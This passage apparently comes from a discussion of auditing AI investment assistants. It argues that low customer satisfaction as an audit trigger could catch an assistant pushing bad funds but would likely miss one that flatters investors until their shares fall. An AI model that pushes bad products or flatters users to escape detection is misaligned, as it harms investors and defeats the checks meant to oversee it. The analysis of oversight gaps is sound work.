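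They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit, but warn that satisfaction can't establish whether a product is dominated. This trigger might help find an assistant that pushes bad funds on people who don't want them. It would be much less likely to catch one that flatters investors, because they may be happy with the advice until their shares fall.
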